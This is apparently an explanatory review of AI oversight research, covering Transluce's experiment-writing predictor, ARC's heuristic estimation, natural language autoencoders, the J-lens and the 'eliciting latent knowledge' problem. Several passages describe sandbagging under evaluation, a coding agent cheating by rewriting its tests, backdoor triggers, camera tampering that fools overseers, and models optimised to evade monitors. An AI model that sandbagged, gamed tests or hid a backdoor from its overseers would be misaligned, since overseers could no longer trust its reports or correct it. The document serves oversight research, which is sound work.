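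Anyone who doubts an answer can look at the features behind it. Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability. A feature whose label included "legal or formal contexts" was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. Huang and colleagues treat this as corroboration but acknowledge that it is hard to test why a refusal occurred. The evidence is weak, because the question invites an answer about self-interest and the label also covers full stops and references to future events. The decoder also worked from these features, so the match may show where its answers came from, but it doesn't show that legal concerns caused the refusals.

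The evidence about an arithmetic mistake is better. Llama often gets comparisons such as 9.11 and 9.9 wrong, and about 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned times and dates. Features for dates were among the most active over 90% of the time. Earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing date-related neurons, so here an experiment on Llama itself supports the decoder's answer.

### Answers that come with an experiment

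Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, plans a much larger predictor at Transluce, the research organisation where Huang and colleagues work. An overseer would ask it a question in English, such as when a model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately performs below its ability. The predictor would turn the question into an experiment written in Python. A simplified version of the plan's example is:

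```
tasks = make_tasks(kind)
watched = [model("[SAFETY EVAL] " + t) for t in tasks]
unwatched = [model(t) for t in tasks]
gap = mean_rating(unwatched) - mean_rating(watched)
output(gap > 1.5)
output(kind)
```

Another language model rates the work from 0 to 10. The program prints whether the rating fell by more than 1.5 points when the prompt mentioned an evaluation, then prints the kind of task on the last line. The predictor has to fill in that last line, given that the line before it was "True".

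This amounts to Bayesian inference. Suppose 70% of the programs use coding tasks and 30% use biology tasks, and that the gap appears in 10% of the coding runs and 70% of the biology runs. If the gap appeared, the probability that the tasks were about biology is

(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75.

Steinhardt conjectures that every well-defined question about oversight can take this form. The programs can change a model's prompt, edit its activations or retrain it, and then measure what happens. Transluce would have a language model write about 100,000 programs based on experiments in published papers, then run each on about 10,000 inputs. A badly translated experiment does no harm, because running the program still gives its true output. However, many outputs depend on another model's ratings, so they are true only in a limited sense.

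Some behaviours are so rare that a predictor trained this way would seldom find them, so a later phase uses reinforcement learning. For a task such as finding prompts that produce a certain behaviour, the reward is the average of

log *p*₀(*x*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *q*(*x*, *y*) + λ · *J*

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is a response, *p*₀ measures how natural the prompt is, *p* is the studied model's probability of giving that response, *q* is the probability with which the predictor proposes the pair, and *J* is the judge's verdict, with weight λ. The third term rewards variety. In an imagined run, the predictor looks for prompts that make a model switch languages spontaneously. Asking outright for a mixture of English and Spanish scores badly, because the switch isn't spontaneous and the proposed response is one the model would rarely write. Asking what a Spanish saying means does better.

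Transluce has published in advance what each stage should achieve:

| Stage | Scale | Result needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A few separate tasks | About 10,000 training sequences, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Success rises steadily on easy tasks and begins on harder ones |
| 2. About 100 tasks together | About 100,000 sequences, 8 to 30 billion parameters | Training on all the tasks improves results on individual ones |
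| 3. No task-specific tuning | 1 to 10 million sequences, 30 to 100 billion parameters | The predictor beats several baselines, then the stage 1 results |
| 4. Reinforcement learning on finding prompts | No target given | Results approach those of evolutionary search with the same computation |
| 5. Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | No target given | Broad training beats separate training for each kind |

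After a final round of training on questions in English, three tests check whether people can rely on the answers. The programs must run. For most new questions, the inputs the predictor proposes must produce the result it predicted. People who took no part in the training must judge, for most questions, that the program captures what the user meant. An overseer can then rerun the code without having to trust the predictor.

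This works much better when the predictor finds something. If it finds a situation in which a model sandbags, anyone can run the program to confirm it. If it finds none, there is nothing to rerun, and the overseer has to rely on how often the predictor has found known cases.

### Arguments that a computer checks

A proof could provide assurance about inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose a small transformer reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to name the largest. Running the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists proves exactly how accurate it is, but takes a lot of computation.

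A researcher might discover that the network attends more to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. A proof can then check the attention on 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers and the copying of 64 numbers, and combine the results to cover every list. This proof is thousands of times shorter than one that checks each list separately, but it has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out. It might guarantee only 90% accuracy for a network that is nearly always right.

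Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, explored this trade-off with small transformers trained to find the largest number. Understanding a network better allowed shorter proofs. They also judged how faithful an explanation was by how close the guarantee came to the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. Somebody or something has to find the explanation, but a person who relies on the guarantee doesn't have to read it.

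The networks had one layer and no feed-forward steps, and the proofs did not lead to new insights. Gross and colleagues identify compounding "structureless errors" as a key obstacle. Suppose three parts of a network each add small errors with no pattern, and each part can lower the right answer's score by up to 0.2. The errors may nearly always cancel, but the proof has to allow for a total of 0.6, so it can't guarantee that the network chooses the right answer if that answer leads by 0.5. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about typical cases.

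The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has worked for years on such heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until somebody identifies a connection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, illustrates this with the question of whether more numbers below 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number with an even count scores +1, each number with an odd count scores −1, and the task is to estimate the average score. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, the total is +40. Sampling assumes that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, so it estimates the average as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The heuristic estimate assumes that the unchecked numbers average zero, so it is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

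The difference matters for safety because a deceptive model might behave well on every input that anyone samples. In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at understanding what networks do, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. The new goal doesn't require people to understand the result. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an outside introduction, contrasts this goal with earlier aims such as producing explanations that people can follow.

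Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of simple feed-forward networks with random weights without running them. Suppose a neuron computes 3*x* + 4*y* and replaces negative results with zero, and that *x* and *y* are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Before the replacement, the result has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. A standard formula then gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2π), about 2.0, without running it on any input. After the replacement, the outputs are no longer normally distributed, so the method also tracks cumulants, which describe the averages, the correlations and departures from the normal distribution. It updates them layer by layer until it reaches the network's output.

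Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks with polynomial activation functions, width *n* and fixed depth, the best version reaches a given small error about *n* times faster than sampling. In experiments on networks of width 256, it was around 1,000 times better than sampling when the networks had two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better when they had four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

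The method did particularly well on rare events. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

These results cover untrained networks. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares them to part of the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. Training gives the weights a structure that simple independence assumptions miss. The Alignment Research Center plans to watch training, record each new structure as it forms, and pass it to the estimator. It also hopes to train models to reduce the estimated probability of a catastrophe. To get more people working on the random case, it launched a public contest to improve its algorithms.

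Heuristic arguments might also reveal when a model gets the desired result for an unusual reason. For example, a coding agent's tests might normally pass because its program works, but pass on one task because the agent rewrote them. A method that had identified the usual mechanism could detect that this mechanism doesn't explain the success, even if nobody had thought to look for rewritten tests. The Center calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It would be extremely valuable, but it is still only an idea. According to the same personal account, nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture, and it has mostly been set aside for now.

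Hilton (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, points readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, about the difficulties of finding explanations, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities. A reader commenting on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* objects that the whole agenda rests on heuristic explanations without results to justify this. The 2026 paper answers some of that criticism, but only for estimation in random networks.

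### Right for the wrong reason

A predictor can be right in every case without identifying the cause of the behavior it predicts. Suppose one correctly forecasts, for all 500 trial tasks, whether a coding agent will cheat by rewriting its tests. The agent cheats when a task is impossible, but in this collection the impossible tasks are the ones with long instructions, and the predictor has only learned to answer "yes" when the instructions are long.

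| Task | What the agent does | What the predictor forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible, long instructions (in the trial) | Rewrites the tests | Rewrites the tests |
| Possible, short instructions (in the trial) | Fixes the program | Fixes the program |
| Impossible, short instructions (new) | Rewrites the tests | Fixes the program |
| Possible, long instructions (new) | Fixes the program | Rewrites the tests |

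An engineer who took the predictor's rule as an explanation would shorten the instructions, and the agent would keep cheating. Padding an easy task with irrelevant text exposes the error, because it changes the forecast but not the agent's behaviour. Steinhardt's plan should catch some of these mistakes, since the predictor has to forecast the effects of changes to prompts, activations and training. The predictor can still rely on a shortcut when no experiment distinguishes it from the real cause.

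If a predictor gave correct answers about every possible change, an overseer could discover the causes by asking enough what-if questions. The predictor would then contain most of what a causal graph provides, but the overseer would have to find the important causes among thousands of correct answers.

### Who oversees the predictor?

A large predictor is itself a neural network, so critics can say that using one adds a second opaque system. It might share the studied model's blind spots or develop faults of its own. The usual reply is that people can judge a predictor by its record, as they judge a weather forecaster, but this requires experiments whose results are known. *PyINE*, by St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues, generates such experiments by running Python programs and recording what happens. It uses the records to build model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known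 flaw, and then measures how well different overseers detect the flaw with limited access and a limited budget.

A good record is less reassuring if the studied model can adapt to the overseer. In a comment on *Oversight assistants turning compute into understanding*, an essay about Transluce's agenda, a reader asks how well overseers will work when developers optimise against them, and how to train them on reward hacks that fool even expert programmers. Developers could use a predictor only for audits and never as a training signal. The model would then have fewer chances to learn what escapes detection, but developers would lose one of the predictor's main uses. Heuristic estimators avoid part of the problem because they are algorithms that people wrote, with no learned behaviour to oversee. They can still fail on a model whose weights hide their structure. Most cryptographers believe that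 a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, so the Center wants to watch the structure form during training.

Even a perfect test record may not show that a predictor can anticipate rare failures. Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in a million. A predictor that always answers "it will behave" has a 99% chance of a perfect score on 10,000 random tests. Steinhardt proposes rewarding the predictor for searching out rare failures, and the Center proposes estimating their probability from the model's weights. Searching can prove that a failure exists but not that there are no others. An estimate could in principle account for failures that nobody finds, but so far the method works only on untrained networks.

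Finally, a number comes without reasoning that people can dispute. If a probe returns 0.97 and stops a training run, the engineer responsible can ask for the threshold or the error rate, but there is no stated reason to check for mistakes. Huang and colleagues' features give the engineer something to examine, although the refusal example shows how loosely a feature's label can support an answer. Anyone can recheck a compact proof, but they can't tell from a weak guarantee whether the network is bad or the explanation is incomplete.

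Steinhardt's assistant is the best answer to this problem because it would provide an experiment that a critic can read, change and repeat. For example, the sandbagging check uses ratings from 0 to 10, but according to the plan's notes, a judge returns a score between 0 and 1. A gap of 1.5 is impossible on that scale, so the program would report that no model ever sandbags. A critic can find that mistake by reading the code, without knowing how the predictor works.

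## How much is lost when internals are put into words

A critic can dispute a written explanation, but it may leave out much of what the network computes. It may contain too little information to rebuild the activation's numbers, and the model may behave differently when it runs on the rebuilt numbers. The activation may also represent something that the language cannot express. Each of these losses can occur without the others. For example, rounding every number in an activation loses digits but may not change any output, while a small error in one important direction could turn a refusal into an answer.

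### How many bits fit in a description

An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, holds at most 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000).

| | Calculation | Most it can hold | Share of the activation's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 bits | 100% |
| 500-token description | 500 × 16.6 | about 8,300 bits | 13% |
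| Eight-token label | 8 × 16.6 | about 133 bits | 0.2% |

These figures are upper limits, reached only if every sequence of tokens is equally likely, including gibberish. English is much more predictable. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) reports a perplexity of 19.5 for a small language model on Wikipedia articles, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19.5 equally likely tokens each time. That is log₂ 19.5, or 4.3 bits per token, so a 500-token description holds only about 2,100 bits.

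The activation's ceiling is even less realistic. The model computes the activation from the tokens it has read, so the activation can't hold more information about the text than those tokens do. After 100 tokens, that is at most 1,660 bits. A 500-token description has room to repeat all 100 tokens, so for short texts the difficulty is deciding what to say. Later layers may also leave much of the activation unused, and if so, the description can omit that part without harm.

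### What a reconstruction score measures

The usual measure of the first kind of loss is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h* is the activation, *ĥ* is the version rebuilt from the text, *h̄* is the average activation, and E is an average over many activations. With invented figures, if activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from *h̄*, and reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

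The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained scored 0.6 to 0.8, so 20 to 40% of the variance was missing. The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the last.

Rewording or translating a description barely affected the FVE, but summarising it in two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to remove contradictions. The reconstructor apparently relies on the details, including some that contradict each other.

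The score leaves out the activation's length. The reward in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, for example, depends only on the angle between the original and rebuilt vectors, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) count as the same activation.

A more serious problem is that variance measures how much a quantity changes across texts, not how much the model uses it. Suppose an activation has two independent parts. One tracks the topic and has a variance of 99, and the other determines whether the model will refuse and has a variance of 1. A description of the topic can reach an FVE of 0.99 without mentioning refusal. A description can also score badly because it omits variation that the model doesn't use. The reconstructor that was given only the last 12 tokens of the document, with no description, reached 0.64, so nearby words can account for much of the variance.

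Comparisons between models also suggest that FVE is a poor guide to usefulness. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether descriptions reveal known information. The comparison is loose because the models differ in other ways. On one of these tests, the main training raised the Opus 4.6 NLA's accuracy only from 83% to 86%.

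*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* gives three possible reasons why a description might omit something useful. The activation may not contain it, the reward may not favour mentioning it, or the verbalizer may not yet have learned to report it. In one test, the descriptions had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the new training methods helped. The researchers suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. If so, little of that information is lost when the activation is put into words, and a better verbalizer wouldn't help much.

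Descriptions can also lose information when each one covers many tokens. Describing every token in a long transcript takes a lot of compute, so the same researchers tried describing the average activation over a stretch of text. As the stretch grew, the descriptions revealed a model's secret word less often, because the word was mainly detectable at the start of the reply. They revealed fabricated facts more often, but only until the stretch became longer than the fabrication.

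### Putting rebuilt activations back

A direct way to measure how much behaviour is lost is to run the model on what the text preserves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with part of a description of an activation. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description indicated that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then rebuilt an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the method worked only about half the time and some of the verses were odd.

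The words about the rhyme therefore captured something the model uses. But the researchers added only a difference to the original activation, which still contained everything the description had missed. The experiment doesn't show how well Claude would write if it had to rely on the description alone.

Furuichi and Tan ran that stricter test with pictures instead of text. They inserted a bottleneck after a middle layer of a 24-layer model. One small network turned each activation of 2,048 numbers into a picture of 32 × 32 pixels in 32 colours, and another rebuilt the activation from the picture. The later layers received only the rebuilt version. Each picture can hold 5,120 bits (1,024 pixels at 5 bits each), about 16% of the 32,768 bits an activation can hold at 16 bits per number.

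| | Perplexity | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.5 | none |
| Any picture allowed | 20.8 | 0.144 |
| Pictures trained to resemble known symbols | 26.2 | 0.303 |

When the pictures could be anything, they looked like noise, but the model predicted text nearly as well as before. Most of the activation's possible bits therefore didn't matter much for this task. Training the pictures to resemble symbols that people recognise, such as a ram, made the predictions much worse, and retraining the later layers reduced the perplexity only to 24.5. The errors seem to be measured relative to the activations' normal variation, which would make the FVE about 0.86 for the unrestricted pictures and 0.70 for the symbols. If so, the model clearly got worse at predicting text at an FVE within the range that NLAs reach. The comparison is rough because the models and texts are different.

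The recognisable pictures also contained information that a viewer would miss. Where the pictures looked most like their symbols, randomly recolouring 1% of the pixels raised the perplexity from 41.2 to 84.1 but hardly changed the resemblance. The visible content had some effect too. In the prompt "My favorite animal is the", replacing one picture with the picture of a bird changed the most likely next word from "elephant" to "bird". In 72 such replacements, the new concept's word came first 14 times and entered the top ten 37 times.

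This method has only 1,613 symbols, so it probably loses more information than a paragraph would. Still, it shows that making a representation readable can lose more information than making it small.

### The words a model is ready to say

Another way to study the loss is to find the part of an activation that is already close to words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) introduces a method for this, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and applies it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

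Suppose a researcher slightly changes one number in a middle-layer activation. Numbers in the last layer will change in response, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these responses, with an entry for every pair of numbers. It varies from text to text, so the researchers average it:

*J* = E[∂*h*ᶠ(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*)], with *t*′ ≥ *t*

Here *h*(*t*) is the middle-layer activation at position *t*, *h*ᶠ(*t*′) is the last-layer activation at the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and 1,000 texts. An activation is read by multiplying it by *J* and then applying the model's usual final step, which turns a last-layer activation into a score for each token. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

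The averaging separates a direction's general tendency from its effect in one context. In an invented example, strengthening a direction changes the score of "spider" by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 in three texts, and the score of "eight" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 and 0.1, so the direction stands for "spider". Its large effect on "eight" was specific to one text, perhaps a question about legs.

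Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the J-lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, tried a similar prompt on Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B, and "spiders" ranked first in the list in layers 22 to 24.

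The J-lens gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than numbers in the activation, so combining enough directions could produce almost any activation, even one that has little to do with words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, all with positive strengths. An activation's J-space component is the point in the J-space nearest to it.

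In the middle layers, about 25 directions were typically in use. This count comes from adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. Together, those directions explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

*J-Space* points out that a share of variance is not a share of the information. It is also a poor guide to how long a description needs to be. Choosing 25 tokens out of 100,000 takes about 330 bits, so a paragraph could easily name them all, although giving their exact strengths would take more space.

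### What a small share of the variance does

Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space component with the rest of the activation in two experiments. In one, Claude thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In the other, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The researchers built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens, split it into its J-space component and the remainder, and replaced one part at a time with the same part of another concept's vector.

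| | J-space component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item: share of the vector's variance | 6–7% | about 93% |
| Naming an item: new item reaches the top five answers | 59% | 5% |
| Two-step questions: share of the vector's variance | 10–15% | 85–90% |
| Two-step questions: answer changes to fit the new concept | 61% | 28% |

Even the 28% came mostly through the J-space. The figure fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space strengths at their original values so that later layers couldn't recreate the new concept there.

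They also suppressed the J-space more broadly, by removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers. They spared the words Claude was about to output, to disrupt its reasoning but not its speech. Claude could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero under the heaviest suppression. On analogies, summaries, translation and sonnets, it did much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

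A model can use the same fact through the J-space for one task and by a different route for another. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

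Both sides of the argument about words can cite these results. Most of an activation's variance lies outside the J-space, the part that represents words the model is ready to output, so a list of those words can't come close to reconstructing the activation. But the J-space carries much of the model's deliberate reasoning, which is often what a reader most wants to know. Gurnee and colleagues warn, however, that a misaligned behaviour could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, in which case the words might not reveal it.

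The J-space also reflects what the model is disposed to say, and people can describe much that lies outside it. The SAE features outside it mostly track syntax and similar routine details, and researchers already have labels for some of them, such as "plural nouns".

Removing one direction at a time can understate how much information a model stores in directions that correspond to words. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested an ordinary Qwen model and two models, Ouro and Huginn, that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. Removing the direction for a key concept in the prompt left the answer unchanged in 72% of cases for Qwen, 71% for Ouro and 61% for Huginn, while removing an unrelated word's direction never changed it. In Ouro, removing the concept during the second pass alone had no effect because later passes recomputed it, but they could not compensate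 for the removal of ten directions.

### Outside views of the J-space

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness that says the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including two neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) note that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items that people usually hold in working memory. They suspect that many of the 25 tokens describe the same thing. A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this: when Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-lens showed only about six of them at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

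In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues suggest that the J-space resembles human thinking in words, and that such thinking is a narrow part of human experience. Gurnee and colleagues say language models might favour words because all they can do is produce tokens. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If they are right, written explanations would miss more of what the workspace contains in such models.

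Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind calls the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming, but when he and two students applied the method to Qwen 3.6 27B, the results were mixed. The tests on foreign languages and misspelled words succeeded, while those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model is weaker. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that the model may represent in closely related ways. The result is still a reason not to assume that every model reasons through the J-space as much as Claude does.

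### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens can name only concepts that fit in a single token. Claude's vocabulary has no token for "blackmail", so the lens shows "black", just as it shows "phot" for "photosynthesis". Many models also split numbers into digits, so, as Nanda points out, they may have a direction for twenty-two but no token for it.

The vocabulary therefore partly determines what the lens reveals. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's group found that these tokens appeared on ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry. When they pushed the model's activations away from these tokens, the model was less likely to recognise a pun. The lens would probably not have shown this with an English vocabulary, even though English can express the idea.

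The template lens is one of two ways Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit. Claude writes passages that lead up to a chosen word without using it. The researchers average the activations at the ends of these passages, then find how that average differs from the averages for other words to get the word's template. With about 12,700 words, this worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude said "Russian", but it said "German" after the researchers swapped Tchaikovsky's template with Beethoven's. But the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the answer too early.

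The oracle lens uses a model trained to propose whole phrases whose directions add up to the activation. On a conversation about an overdose, its phrases included "that's dangerous" before the assistant had replied. Phrases can also state how concepts relate, unlike a list such as "spider, legs, eight". On average, the phrases explained 31% of the variance. This figure was calculated after a rescaling that gives all directions equal weight, so it isn't comparable with an NLA's FVE.

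The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, is designed to handle the very noisy Jacobians that some texts and positions produce. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and learns which groups to discard. In preliminary tests it revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens. It is a direct replacement for the J-lens, so it still reports single tokens.

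### Could mathematics say what English can't?

Longer phrases help only if English can express the content, and numbers may be a case where it can't. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries, months, animals and number words in various questions, the number-word swaps worked worst. The researchers suggest that Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them in a form that doesn't match the number tokens.

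One candidate is a helix, which extends the circle that small networks use for modular addition. Suppose a model represents the number *n* as

(cos(2π*n*/10), sin(2π*n*/10), *n*/10)

Then 27 is at (−0.31, −0.95, 2.7) and 37 is at (−0.31, −0.95, 3.7). The first two coordinates give the last digit, and the third gives the size. English can name the number, 27, and describe the shape as a spiral that completes a turn every ten numbers. The formula also lets us predict that rotating the point by a tenth of a turn and raising it by 0.1 would make the model act as if the number were 28.

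Similarly, suppose a model tracks its position in a 100-character line of text by placing the start, middle and end at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the other positions on the half-circle between them. The point halfway between the start and the end is (0, 0), which doesn't represent the middle or any other position. Separate labels such as "near the start" and "near the middle" would hide that the positions belong to one scale. The formula (cos(π*n*/100), sin(π*n*/100)) gives the point for every position *n*.

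Claude can put such a count into words when a task requires it. Gurnee and colleagues had it continue text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing the directions for numbers had no effect. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-lens and Claude answered "46". Replacing the directions for the forties with those for the sixties changed the answer to "65".

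The hardest case may be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that training has planted in a model and that only a certain trigger sets off. If the trigger is an odd string such as "zq-41", a description can quote it. But it could also be a statistical pattern. Suppose the backdoor opens when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀ > 3

where each *x* is how often a particular word occurs in a document and each *w* is a learned weight. The formula is exact, and a program could use it to check any document. But at 16 bits each, the weights take up to 16,000 bits, nearly twice the ceiling for a 500-token description, and a person who read them all might understand no more than before.

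If the large weights all belonged to British spellings, however, the four words "opens on British spelling" would convey nearly everything. If the weights followed no pattern, neither English nor mathematics could describe them more briefly than a full list. Mathematics helps most between these extremes, where the content has a regular structure that English can only describe roughly, as with the helix.

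## Whether the words describe the model or the describer

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge and tendencies. When it writes that the studied model represents a user as a Russian speaker, it may have found this in the activation, or it may be making the same guess as any good reader of the conversation.

### The guarded diamond

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a general form of this problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecasts, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video looks best to them. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so a sequence that looks good on video might involve a fake diamond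 or a camera that someone has tampered with.

The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and two kinds of reporter would get all of those cases right. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the diamond into words. A human simulator answers with what it predicts a person watching the video would believe.

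| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief took it and tampered with the camera | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case distinguishes them, and the training data can't include it with the right answer because the people writing the answers would be fooled too. If those people make mistakes, training even favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

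The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses one proposed remedy, which is to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the predictor's state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that fit the video. Its answers would then vary with the state without revealing what the state represents.

Verbalizers face a similar problem, because their training descriptions usually come from someone who has read the text but not the activation. An NLA also goes through later training, in which the reward depends on rebuilding the activation, not on what a person believes. Several experiments have tested whether this training is enough to solve the problem.

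### Answering without the activation

Privileged information is information about a model that is available from its internals but not from its inputs and outputs. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether the usual tests of verbalizers require it. In these tests, the target model reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, without the activations. The table shows average accuracy on six kinds of fact.

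| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text and question only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Decoder trained with Pan and colleagues' method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The decoder may still have used the activations, but nobody can tell from a test that a model passes equally well without them.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a verbalizer could succeed by recovering the input text. They trained a separate model to rebuild texts from activations and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt texts. Llama's accuracy again averaged 0.64 with activations from every token, but was about 0.3 with a single activation. The latter is somewhat below the accuracy of Patchscopes, which gets credit if any of its many attempts contains the answer. The activations therefore hold enough of the text for a verbalizer to reconstruct it and answer from its own knowledge,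 but this doesn't prove that verbalizers work that way.

The most revealing test used facts that only one of the models knew. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. The verbalizer never saw the biographies. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another the researchers shuffled them between people, and in a third the names and attributes were both fantasy. These are the accuracies for country of origin with Llama:

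| | Text and question only | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the names | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled attributes | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy names and attributes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The decoder scored 0.72 mostly by guessing from names, not by reading what the target model had learned. When it was given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones. If the target had learned that someone with a typically Brazilian name came from Norway, the decoder would probably still have answered "Brazil".

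Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement, so that the verbalizer had been trained on the fantasy facts and the target had not. A verbalizer that only reported information from the target would have scored zero, but this one was right 12 to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been guesses among a small set of options, but the verbalizer could only have learned those options from its own training.

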